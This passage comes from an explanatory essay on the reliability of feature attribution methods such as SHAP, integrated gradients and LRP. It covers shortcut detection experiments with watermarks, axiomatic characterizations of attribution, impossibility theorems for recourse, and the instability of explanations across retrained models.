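| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

On the disturbed network, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the true ranking. Strange inputs explain much of this, but insertion wasn't very accurate on the other network either.

Domeniconi and colleagues carried out a similar check with their shapes. Average Drop, a popular measure, was the least accurate. It multiplies the image by the attribution map and records how far the score falls, so a map that marks every pixel as fully important leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect result. ROAD, the test that fills removed pixels with noisy estimates, was much better at exposing such uninformative maps.

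A network that counts colours is very different from one that reads X-rays. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they use the test to catch bad methods. Passing it doesn't show that a method will be faithful on other networks.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues published the most direct test of whether attribution can reveal a shortcut. In a well-known success for the field, layer-wise relevance propagation was applied to a network that classified photographs of horses, and it highlighted a photographer's watermark that was much more common in one class. Nobody had checked whether the method would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it, though people usually conclude that the method revealed what the network had learned.

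Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top. In the second, half of each had it, so it said nothing about the animal. In the third, none had it. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five ways of splitting the photographs and five sets of starting weights. These are the average AUCs:

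| Training photographs | Tested with informative watermarks | Tested with uninformative watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative watermarks | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Uninformative watermarks | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row learned the shortcut, since they did much worse when the watermark stopped being informative. Those in the middle row did about equally well whether or not it was informative.

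The researchers then made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods. For each map they divided the average attribution of a watermark pixel by the average attribution of all pixels, ignoring signs. A ratio of 1 means that the watermark's pixels got no special treatment. If attributions reveal shortcuts, the ratio should be much higher for the networks that had learned this one. Here are the averages for photographs of cats with the watermark:

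| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector (no model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark for every kind of network, and most strongly for networks trained without watermarks. On the copies without the watermark, the ratios were mostly close to 1. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, gave a ratio similar to those of most methods.

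Clark and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained, using R², which runs from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Whether the photograph had a watermark explained between 0.45 and 0.67, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 0.02 to 0.03. The difference between informative and uninformative watermarks was in the right direction and too consistent to be chance, but a developer looking at a map would not notice it. Placing the watermark in random positions gave similar results.

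They considered several explanations. If the methods mainly highlighted unfamiliar things, only the networks that had never seen a watermark should have produced high ratios. If the cause were suppression, where a network uses the watermark to correct for its effect on the pixels underneath, the networks that had never seen a watermark should have produced lower ratios. They think the best explanation is *salience*, meaning that the methods highlight whatever is bright or has sharp edges.

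To separate brightness from edges, they reversed how colours were stored, so that high numbers meant dark instead of light. The photographs looked the same, and new networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermarked area *less* attribution than when the watermark was absent, even for networks that relied on the watermark. Deconvolution, LRP-αβ and the edge detector still gave that area more.

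This looks like the earlier problem of black pixels and a black baseline. LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP both tend to give little attribution to a pixel with a value near zero. Zero stood for black in the usual coding and white in the reversed coding, so a pale watermark had high values in the first experiment and low values in the second. Few people who look at a saliency map would think to check which coding was used.

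A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs, which made darkness as informative as lightness. A faithful method should therefore have given brightness similar weight in dark and light images. The methods other than Deconvolution gave it more weight in light images than in dark ones, even for networks that had learned no link between brightness and the label.

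### How much of this is method error

These results don't show that the maps are independent of the network, although Clark and colleagues come close to saying so. They controlled whether the watermark was informative, which isn't quite the same as whether it affected the score. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.898 on clean photographs but 0.847 when most of the dog photographs had a watermark. The unfamiliar mark was changing the networks' scores, so a faithful map should have highlighted it to some extent. Clark and colleagues' measure also ignores the signs of the map's values, which changed the most when weights were randomized in the 2018 tests.

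The study is more damaging to the use of attribution for detecting shortcuts. A developer who sees a highlighted watermark wants to know whether the network learned it as a shortcut, but networks that had learned it produced nearly the same ratio as networks that hadn't. By the earlier calculation with 100 pneumonia models, a highlighted watermark is almost useless as a warning. Cardozo and colleagues' second model could distinguish such groups, but it used many more details than one ratio and learned from many known examples.

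The experiment tested only one type of small network and used each method's default settings. Clark and colleagues also didn't control for the animals, which may have received more attribution than the watermark in some photographs. Repeating the test on large medical networks, and with LIME and Grad-CAM, would help show whether the result applies to them.

Salience could also explain some apparent successes, since brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the tissue around them. It could explain successes in tests with planted features too. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SHAP did best with watermarks, and it may have highlighted them partly because they were easy to see.

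### Planted features and a dry run

Planted features may not resemble the ones that matter in practice. A watermark is small, has a clear boundary and is the same in every image. A real shortcut may be a slight difference in contrast across the whole X-ray, and a network may combine it with real signs of disease. Finding a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a subtler shortcut. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a planted feature the model relies on almost completely will probably struggle with a fainter one. Clark and colleagues want benchmarks whose informative features blend into the image, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using image-generating models to make more realistic ones.

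For now, Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a *dry run* before explaining the real model. In a dry run, developers train other models that are certain to use a known feature, and check that the planned attribution method highlights it. For a pneumonia model, this could mean shuffling the diagnoses of some X-rays, adding a small timestamp to those now labelled as pneumonia, and training a network of the same type until it can predict the new labels on images it has not seen.

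Because Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms, the developers could add a second group of networks, trained with the timestamp on equal shares of both classes. They would check that adding or removing the timestamp hardly changes these networks' scores, and then count how often the method highlights it in each group. These counts would replace the two rates assumed in the earlier calculation. The developers should repeat the test with a fainter feature, such as a change in contrast, because the rates for a timestamp may be too optimistic.

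Adebayo and colleagues also advise developers who want to confirm a suspected shortcut to choose images that contain it and compute the attribution for the class it is supposed to indicate. A map for an image without the shortcut, or for another class, may show no sign of it.

Testing an attribution method on models whose reliance is known requires training data and enough computing power to train several networks, so a hospital or a defendant would have to ask the developer for the results.

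## Integrated gradients and the use of axioms in place of tests

Testing an attribution method on specially built models doesn't guarantee that it will work on the real one. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted guarantees that hold for every model, so they listed properties, or *axioms*, that any sound attribution method should have. A method that violates an axiom is flawed, and we can tell this without knowing what the model relied on. They then designed integrated gradients to satisfy the axioms.

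### The properties

Completeness is one of these properties. The others are below.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the case and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | Two defendants differ only in age and get different scores, so age can't get zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two models that give the same score for every input get the same attributions | Writing 2x₁ as x₁ + x₁ changes nothing |
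| Linearity | If a score is a weighted sum of other models' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs | A hospital that averages two networks' scores can average their attributions |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the score gets zero | A court's model ignores the defendant's file number |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the score, and they have equal values in the case and in the baseline, they get equal attributions | Fever and rash in the AND model |

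Implementation invariance matters because training from different random starting weights can produce different networks that compute the same function. The explanation of a patient's prediction shouldn't depend on which of these networks training happened to produce.

Sensitivity is a weaker requirement than it sounds because it applies only when the input and the baseline differ in one feature. In the OR example, the patient and the baseline differ in two, so single removal gives both symptoms zero without violating sensitivity. Completeness rules that result out because it requires the attributions to add up to 1.

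### Which methods break them

The gradient breaks sensitivity when a score has levelled off. LIME can break it too, if all its altered copies fall in the flat region. Guided Backprop and Deconvolution break it for another reason, which this small network shows:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the score from 2 to 0. But both methods discard negative values on the way back through the network, so they always give x₂ an attribution of zero. In the same way, a map could omit a finding that counts against a disease.

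DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid flat regions by taking large steps, but they break implementation invariance. Consider a second network:

G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

F and G always give the same score. When x₁ is at least 1, both do the same subtraction, and when x₁ is less than 1, both give 0. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the score rises from 0 to 1. In F, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, an average slope of ½. DeepLIFT therefore gives x₁ an attribution of 3 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ an attribution of −0.5. In G, the average slope is 1 for the outer ReLU and ⅔ for the inner one, which applies only to x₁, so DeepLIFT gives x₁ an attribution of 2 and x₂ an attribution of −1.

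Ordinary slopes don't have this problem. By the chain rule, multiplying the slopes of successive layers gives the slope of the whole function, no matter how it is divided into layers. This rule can fail for average slopes over a large step when several features feed into one unit, because the unit's average slope depends on how all of them changed. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a formula for a single chain of quantities, which is a poor example because the intermediate terms cancel and the rule holds.

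Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a similar fault in DeepSHAP, which applies Shapley values layer by layer. Suppose a model multiplies three symptoms together and the patient has all three. If the network multiplies the first two and then the third, DeepSHAP gives ¼, ¼ and ½. If it starts with the last two, DeepSHAP gives ½, ¼ and ¼. Both results also break symmetry, whereas Shapley values for the whole model are ⅓ each.

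They also tested Shapley values with conditional replacement, using data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features, but the other seven got non-zero attributions too. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made the attributions of all ten features identical, and so uninformative. With the noise, no two patients had exactly the same value for any feature, so any single feature was enough to identify the patient in the data and recover the model's score.

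### Adding up slopes along a path

Gradients satisfy implementation invariance, but they are zero where the score is flat, so they can miss a feature that affected the score. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the path from the baseline to the case, including the stretch where the score was still rising.

The route is the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. At α = ½, every feature is halfway between its two values. A feature's attribution is its total change times its average slope along the line:

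aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As x goes from 0 to 2, the slope of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1 until x = 1 and 0 after that. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct attribution of 1.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) be the score at point α on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

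h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

with the slopes measured at that point. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

This proof needs some care with neural networks, because a ReLU has a kink where its slope is undefined. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that completeness can fail even if the score is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere, which the 2017 paper assumed was enough. For example, Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under a stricter condition that limits how fast the score can change, which common networks meet. The line also mustn't run along a kink. For max(x₁, x₂), the line from (0,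 0) to (1, 1) does, so the attributions are undefined.

Scores that jump are a bigger problem. In the version of the risk score where priors count double for anyone under 30, the 25-year-old and the baseline person were 9.5 points apart. On the straight line between them, age reaches 30 two-thirds of the way from the baseline, where the person has 4 priors, and the score jumps by 4. Integrated gradients misses the jump because it has no slope, so the method gives 4 points to priors and 1.5 to age and leaves 4 unexplained. It can't explain models made of decision trees, because their scores change only in such jumps.

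In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

aᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the total with the actual difference in score and add points if it's too far off. For the AND model, 20 points give each symptom 0.525, for a total of 1.05, and 300 points bring the total to about 1.003. Integrated gradients takes far less computation than estimating Shapley values for an image. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes a class of networks that need only one pass with a zero baseline. In the simplest of them, doubling every input value doubles the score, so the slopes are the same all along the line.

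### One model with two defensible answers

Suppose a model's score is the lower of two test results, F = min(x₁, x₂). The score is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 for a patient whose results are 1 and 3, so the attribution divides one point between the two results.

Along the straight line, the second result is always three times the first, so the score equals x₁. Its slope is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so integrated gradients gives the whole point to x₁ and nothing to x₂. To compute the Shapley values, we raise one result at a time. Raising either result alone leaves the minimum at 0, and then raising the other adds the whole point. Each result is raised second in half the orders, so each gets ½.

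Both methods are complete and have all the properties in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

The better answer depends on what the doctor wants to know. Zero is a good answer if the doctor wants to know whether a slightly higher second result would have raised the score, because it wouldn't have. But suppose the laboratory mixed up the second sample and the true result is 0. Correcting the result would lower the score from 1 to 0, yet an attribution of zero would have given the doctor no reason to check that sample.

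The attributions from integrated gradients can also change abruptly. If the results are 1 and 1.01, the first gets all the credit, and if they are 1 and 0.99, the second does. Ordinary measurement error could therefore reverse the explanation while barely changing the score. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that if the model's slopes change gradually, there is a limit to how fast the attributions can change, but that this limit can fail for networks with ReLU or max functions.

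Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes agree. Under the AND and OR models, both give ½ to each symptom. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, showed that for smooth functions the two methods agree on every case and baseline only if the function is a sum of terms, each of which either depends on a single feature or is a product in which no feature appears more than once.

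### From cost sharing to a claim of uniqueness

That theorem is older than integrated gradients because the underlying formula comes from economics. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a method that economists use to divide the cost of a project among its participants. Everyone's demand grows from zero in the same proportion, and each participant pays for the cost that their own demand adds along the way. Shapley values with a fixed baseline correspond to a different rule, which adds the participants' full demands one at a time and averages the cost each one adds over all possible orders.

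Shapley values and integrated gradients are closely connected. If we cut each feature's change into many small steps and take all the steps in random order, the routes cluster around the straight line. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the Shapley values for these steps approach integrated gradients if the function is smooth.

Sun and Sundararajan used the cost-sharing methods to explain changes in the value of any known formula. In one example, a firm's spending on an imported good is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each input's change by its slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. The straight-line method gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

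The 2017 paper claimed more for integrated gradients than that it had good properties. The argument had two steps:

1. The only methods with implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy property are *path methods*, which add up slopes along some route from the baseline to the case.
2. The straight line is the only route that also guarantees symmetry.

The paper acknowledged that averaging over several routes, as Shapley values do, can also satisfy all the axioms. Even with this exception, both steps turned out to be wrong.

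Lerma and Lucas found the fault in the second step. Symmetry constrains a method only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and a curve in all the others. They saw no reason to prefer such a method, but its existence shows that symmetry doesn't single out the straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents a path that adapts to the network and argues that this path also preserves symmetry.

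The first step relied on a theorem about cost sharing, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's score can fall as a feature rises, so negative attributions must be allowed, and some very odd methods then satisfy the axioms.

Their counterexample uses the formula of the AND model, x₁ × x₂. The patient has a fever and no rash, so the score is 0, the same as the baseline's. The route goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0). The first leg adds nothing, the second adds 1 for fever, and the third subtracts 1 for rash. The attributions are therefore 1 and −1, although the patient's score and rash value both match the baseline's. This method satisfies all four properties in the first step, but no average of routes that avoid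 backtracking could produce its result.

They found the same flaw in two later uniqueness claims, including one by Sundararajan and Najmi. One counterexample is a method for single-feature models that always reports the contribution with the wrong sign.

### Repairing the claim

The repair adds a property called *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no feature get a negative attribution if moving features from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the score. The detour violates this property. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for smooth models, a method has this property along with completeness, linearity and the dummy property exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths never backtrack.

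Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both in that group, so choosing between them takes still more assumptions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets that leave only integrated gradients. Each set contains at least one assumption that Shapley values don't meet:

| Distinctive assumption | What it means |
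|---|---|
| A single path | The method uses one route without backtracking, preserves symmetry, and gives the same result in Celsius as in Fahrenheit |
| Proportionality | If the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values |
| Symmetric monotonicity | If one feature's slope is never higher than another's, its attribution per unit of change isn't higher either |
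| A rule for powers | In a product of powers, each feature's share is proportional to its exponent |

The first three sets also include some of the basic properties, and the fourth includes a condition that extends the rule from products to other smooth functions.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the two methods differ on proportionality. Suppose a score is the cube of a person's total number of convictions, and the person has 5 in one county and 1 in another, so the score is 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 to the first county and 36 to the second, so each conviction counts for 36. Shapley values give 170 and 46, so the lone conviction counts for 46 and the others for 34 each. Integrated gradients looks fairer here, but proportionality would be harder to defend if the features were age and blood pressure, which there is little reason to add together. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn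 themselves say that proportionality seems, at first glance, more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

Accepting the rule for powers is close to assuming the answer. The rule may suit some formulas, but someone who doesn't already favour integrated gradients has little reason to accept it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn don't claim to have found the best method and doubt that one exists. In cost sharing, economists have proved that no method can have every desirable property. Sarpong and Commey conclude that choosing an attribution method means choosing which axioms to keep.

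### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues say that their approach rules out artifacts of the method, so any that remain come from the data or the network. That claim is too strong, but the approach does rule out some specific artifacts. A developer using integrated gradients on a suitable network knows that a strange result doesn't come from how someone arranged the layers, and that features the network ignores get no credit.

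Integrated gradients can help find real faults. In a network that predicts how molecules behave, the method gave identical attributions to several atoms in the same molecule, even though they had different neighbours. It took an inspection of the network to confirm that these strange attributions were faithful. The network's design made it treat atoms identically if they were of the same type and had the same number of each kind of bond.

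The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. For the AND model and a patient with both symptoms, integrated gradients gives each symptom ½ if the baseline is a patient with neither. If the baseline is a patient with only a fever, it gives 0 to the fever and 1 to the rash, as Sarpong and Commey show. The method satisfies the axioms in both cases. Sundararajan and Najmi see some value in this freedom. A bank could explain a refused loan using a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that only things the applicant can change get any credit or blame. But choosing that baseline requires knowing what the applicant needs, which no axiom specifies.

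The axioms also don't guarantee that the inputs along the path are realistic. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the straight line from a black image passes through dimmer copies of the same picture, which are more realistic than the mixtures of black and original pixels that Shapley values require. For features that are either present or absent, the inputs used by Shapley values are more realistic. A model that computes x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ gives every real patient the same score as the AND model, because 0 and 1 don't change when raised to a power. Yet integrated gradients gives fever 100/101 of the credit and the rash 1/101, while Shapley values still give ½ each. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the two models can give different scores when fever is set between 0 and 1, even though no real patient has such a value.

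The dummy property is also of limited help in detecting shortcuts. It applies only to a feature that never affects the score for any input, and few pixels meet that condition in a trained image network. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, integrated gradients highlighted the mark whether or not it had been informative in training. That result broke none of the axioms, because none of them specifies how much credit a feature should get when the network uses it only a little. A developer would still have to do the dry run to find out whether a highlighted mark is a shortcut.

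## What attributions cannot tell about changed inputs and retrained models

An attribution doesn't necessarily show how the prediction would change if the input changed, though people often read it that way. A borrower who learns that low savings hurt the application will probably conclude that higher savings would have helped, but none of the axioms guarantees this. An example with one feature shows why completeness doesn't.

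Suppose a bank's model uses only x, an applicant's savings on some scale, and a higher score makes approval more likely. The baseline is x = 0, where the score is 0, and the applicant has x = 1 and a score of 0.6. Since x is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 0.6. Here are three models that fit this description:

| Shape of the model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.1 | Attribution of x |
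|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| Rises, then levels off before 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rises until 0.8, then falls | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Slightly higher savings would help under one model, make no difference under another and hurt under the third. The attribution is correct for all three because it measures how far the score has moved from the baseline, but it contains no information about the score at 1.1.

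This problem does not appear in the original risk score because the score is linear, so one fewer conviction always lowers it by one point. Someone who first learns about attribution from such an example could easily expect a neural network to behave the same way.

### A limit on what anyone can infer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. They treat the reader of an attribution as someone carrying out a test. The reader has a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a moderate increase in one feature would raise the score, and answers it from the attributions by some rule. The rule can be as complicated as the reader likes and can involve chance. Two numbers describe how good it is:

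sensitivity = the lowest probability of answering "yes" among all models for which "yes" is right

specificity = the lowest probability of answering "no" among all models for which "no" is right

The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A reader who ignores the attributions and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. So no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

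The proof uses two models that have the same attributions but different answers to the question, such as the steadily rising model and the one that falls after 0.8. Any rule is given the same number, 0.6, for both models, so it returns "yes" with the same probability, q, for both. Its sensitivity is at most q, because "yes" is right for the first model, and its specificity is at most 1 − q, because "no" is right for the second. Sensitivity and specificity therefore can't add up to more than 1.

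Having more features doesn't necessarily make attributions more informative about a model's behaviour near the case. In a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, integrated gradients computes a feature's attribution as the height of its curve at the case minus its height at the baseline. SHAP with marginal replacement instead subtracts the curve's average height over the background set. We can draw each curve near the case however we like, then raise or lower the part near the baseline to get any attribution we choose. Any list of attributions is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the case.

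This construction requires models flexible enough to have one shape near the case and another farther away, as neural networks are. It also requires a baseline at least partly outside the range of changes the reader is asking about. If savings are the only feature and a borrower asks what would happen if savings fell to the baseline, the attribution gives the exact answer.

Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem, which concerns what a reader can infer from methods that have both completeness and linearity. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives SHAP and integrated gradients as examples of methods that have both, and Sarpong and Commey list both among the properties of integrated gradients.

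### Seeking a better outcome and looking for shortcuts

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is *recourse*, finding a change that would turn a refusal into an approval. As the table shows, a borrower told that savings contributed +0.6 can't tell from that number whether saving more would help.

The other task is detecting a shortcut, where a developer wants to know whether the score depends on a feature at all. A feature the model never uses gets an attribution of zero, but so can a feature that affects the score. Suppose the score is 0.6 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0.6 at x = 1. The attribution at x = 1, relative to x = 0, is zero, even though halving x would reduce the score to 0.

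The opposite mistake is possible too. In the second model in the table, x gets an attribution of 0.6, although changing x slightly would not change the score.

The bound describes the worst case over a large class of models, and attributions might work better on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets. There too, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little or no better than random guessing at these tasks. These experiments matter more than the theorem to readers who doubt that curves like the third one in the table occur in practice.

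### What escapes the theorem

A linear model's attributions can show the effect of changing an input, because the model's slopes are the same everywhere. Dividing a feature's attribution by the distance between its value and the baseline gives the slope, which gives the effect of any change in that feature. More generally, a lender that builds its model so that the score never falls as savings rise can promise that extra savings won't lower an applicant's score. But that promise depends only on how the lender built the model, not on the attribution.

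The gradient gives the effect of a very small change in an input, by definition. SHAP and integrated gradients don't, because they combine the slope at the case with the model's behavior elsewhere. But nobody knows in advance how small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect accurately. In the model that falls after 0.8, an applicant at 0.79 has a gradient of 1, yet raising x to 0.89 lowers the score from 0.79 to 0.71.

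The most useful alternative is for a user to run the model again with the changed input, such as a higher savings figure, and see the new score. For a question about a range of values, they can try many values from it. If at least 5% of the allowed values would lead to approval, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including one that does, however the score varies across the range.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for direct querying, which they calculate takes about 20,000 runs of the model. Attribution doesn't necessarily take fewer runs. In the credit experiments by Hwang and colleagues, SHAP took about 100,000 for each prediction, though that covered ten features.

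### Reasons that offer no way out

Lenders face this problem whenever they turn attributions into the reasons for a refusal. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call many of these "reasons without recourse". In one example, a model trained on a public credit dataset refuses an applicant. The four features with the largest SHAP values include age, which nobody can change, and use of available credit, which would not lead to approval if changed alone. Changing either monthly income or whether the applicant has multiple credit lines could lead to approval, but neither feature is among the four.

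Their alternative is a *responsiveness score*, the share of allowed changes to one feature that produce the desired decision:

responsiveness = number of allowed values that lead to approval / number of allowed values

Someone first has to write down which changes are possible. For example, people can't change their age at will, and the number of late payments has to be whole. The method then runs the model on the possible values or a sample of them.

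In their worked example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible reductions lead to approval, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so its responsiveness is 1, and age has a responsiveness of 0. A single attribution for the number of loans could not show the applicant that paying off one loan would help but paying off two would not.

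Some people have no recourse. In another example, a model approves applicants only if they are under 60 and have at least $60,000 in savings. An applicant over 60 with less than $60,000 fails both conditions, and failing either is enough for refusal. With an approved applicant as the baseline, the Shapley values therefore divide the drop in the model's output from 1 to 0 equally, with −½ for age and −½ for savings. A notice based on these values could name low savings as a main reason for refusal. The applicant might then save for years, even though their age rules out approval.

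Cheon and colleagues recommend telling the developer or a regulator about such cases instead of sending the applicant an ordinary list of reasons. But a responsiveness of zero for every feature doesn't prove that the applicant can't change the decision, since changing two features together may change it. The score also counts every allowed change equally, so a feature can look responsive because of changes that hardly anyone could make, such as doubling their income.

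Like an attribution, a responsiveness score describes the model, not what would happen to the borrower. For example, a borrower who takes a second job to raise their income may also end up with a shorter employment history, but the changed record may not include that.

### Two equally good models with opposite explanations

An attribution that correctly shows which features a model relied on may not hold after retraining, even if the predictions stay the same. In the earlier example, a court file lists a defendant's convictions twice, from two agencies. One training run may produce a model that uses only the first entry, and another may produce one that uses only the second. As long as the entries agree, the two models give every defendant the same score, but faithful attributions credit the first entry in one model and the second in the other.

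Caraker and colleagues turned this situation into a theorem, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean. It says that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful.** If a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
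- **Complete.** The ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

"Complete" here means only that no two features tie in the ranking, not that the attributions add up to the difference in score.

Suppose feature A has a larger attribution than feature B in the model from one training run, and a smaller one in the model from another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say A. If the ranking is also stable, it must put A first for both models, so it isn't faithful to the model in which B has the larger attribution.

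The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, since a single list can't match two models that rank features differently. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this is no criticism of SHAP, which may have described each model correctly. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often real training runs produce such different rankings. Correlation between two features isn't enough to cause this, because if one is clearly more useful, nearly every run will rank it higher.

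Their results for a breast cancer dataset show the difference. Over 50 training runs, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, which had a correlation of 0.98 and almost the same importance, swapped places 48% of the time. Average area and the average number of indentations in the outline swapped only 2% of the time, because their importance differed despite a correlation of 0.82. Data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a US lender, had no unstable pairs. An applicant's age and length of credit history were strongly correlated, but age contributed about three times as much.

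### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed between models trained on the same dataset. They used XGBoost, a program that builds models from decision trees. They ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least three of its 20 models disagreed with the others about the order of a pair.

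Of the 77 datasets, 71 had correlated pairs and 52 (68%) were unstable. The share that were unstable was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Part of this difference is probably because datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable. An unstable pair could also be near the bottom of the ranking, where nobody would care about the order.

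Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative figure, because 20 models will often fail to reveal a pair that swaps 10% of the time. But the method can also overstate instability. They calculate that a pair that swaps only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable, so a dataset with a hundred such pairs would produce seven or eight false alarms on average. When they repeated the analysis with other settings on eight of the datasets, between 50% and 75% of them were unstable, so the general finding seems sound even if 68% is not exact.

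SHAP's own sampling noise adds to this variation between models and can change the explanation of a single model. Caraker and colleagues compared the two effects on the breast cancer data. When they explained one neural network 20 times, 47 of the 435 pairs of features were unstable. When they instead trained 20 networks, 380 pairs were unstable. More computing would remove most of the instability caused by sampling but hardly any of that caused by retraining.

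### Averaging over many models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose gives up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance over them. To decide whether two features differ, it compares the gap between their averages with how much that gap varies from model to model:

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

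If Z is below 1.96, the two features count as tied. A bank would then report both income and debt-to-income ratio instead of picking one by chance.

They generally recommend averaging over at least 25 models, but some pairs of features need more. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of swapping only from 45% to 30%. The rate fell to zero with 50, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 was the same and the rate had to be zero. Their formula suggests that this pair would need about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%.

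The larger difficulty is that the average describes a training process, while a bank or court uses one model. In the example with two conviction entries, averaging gives each entry ½. That fairly summarizes what training tends to produce, but it is false of every individual model, because each uses one entry and ignores the other. If the first agency's entry is wrong, a defendant needs to know whether the court's model used it. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

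### Single predictions

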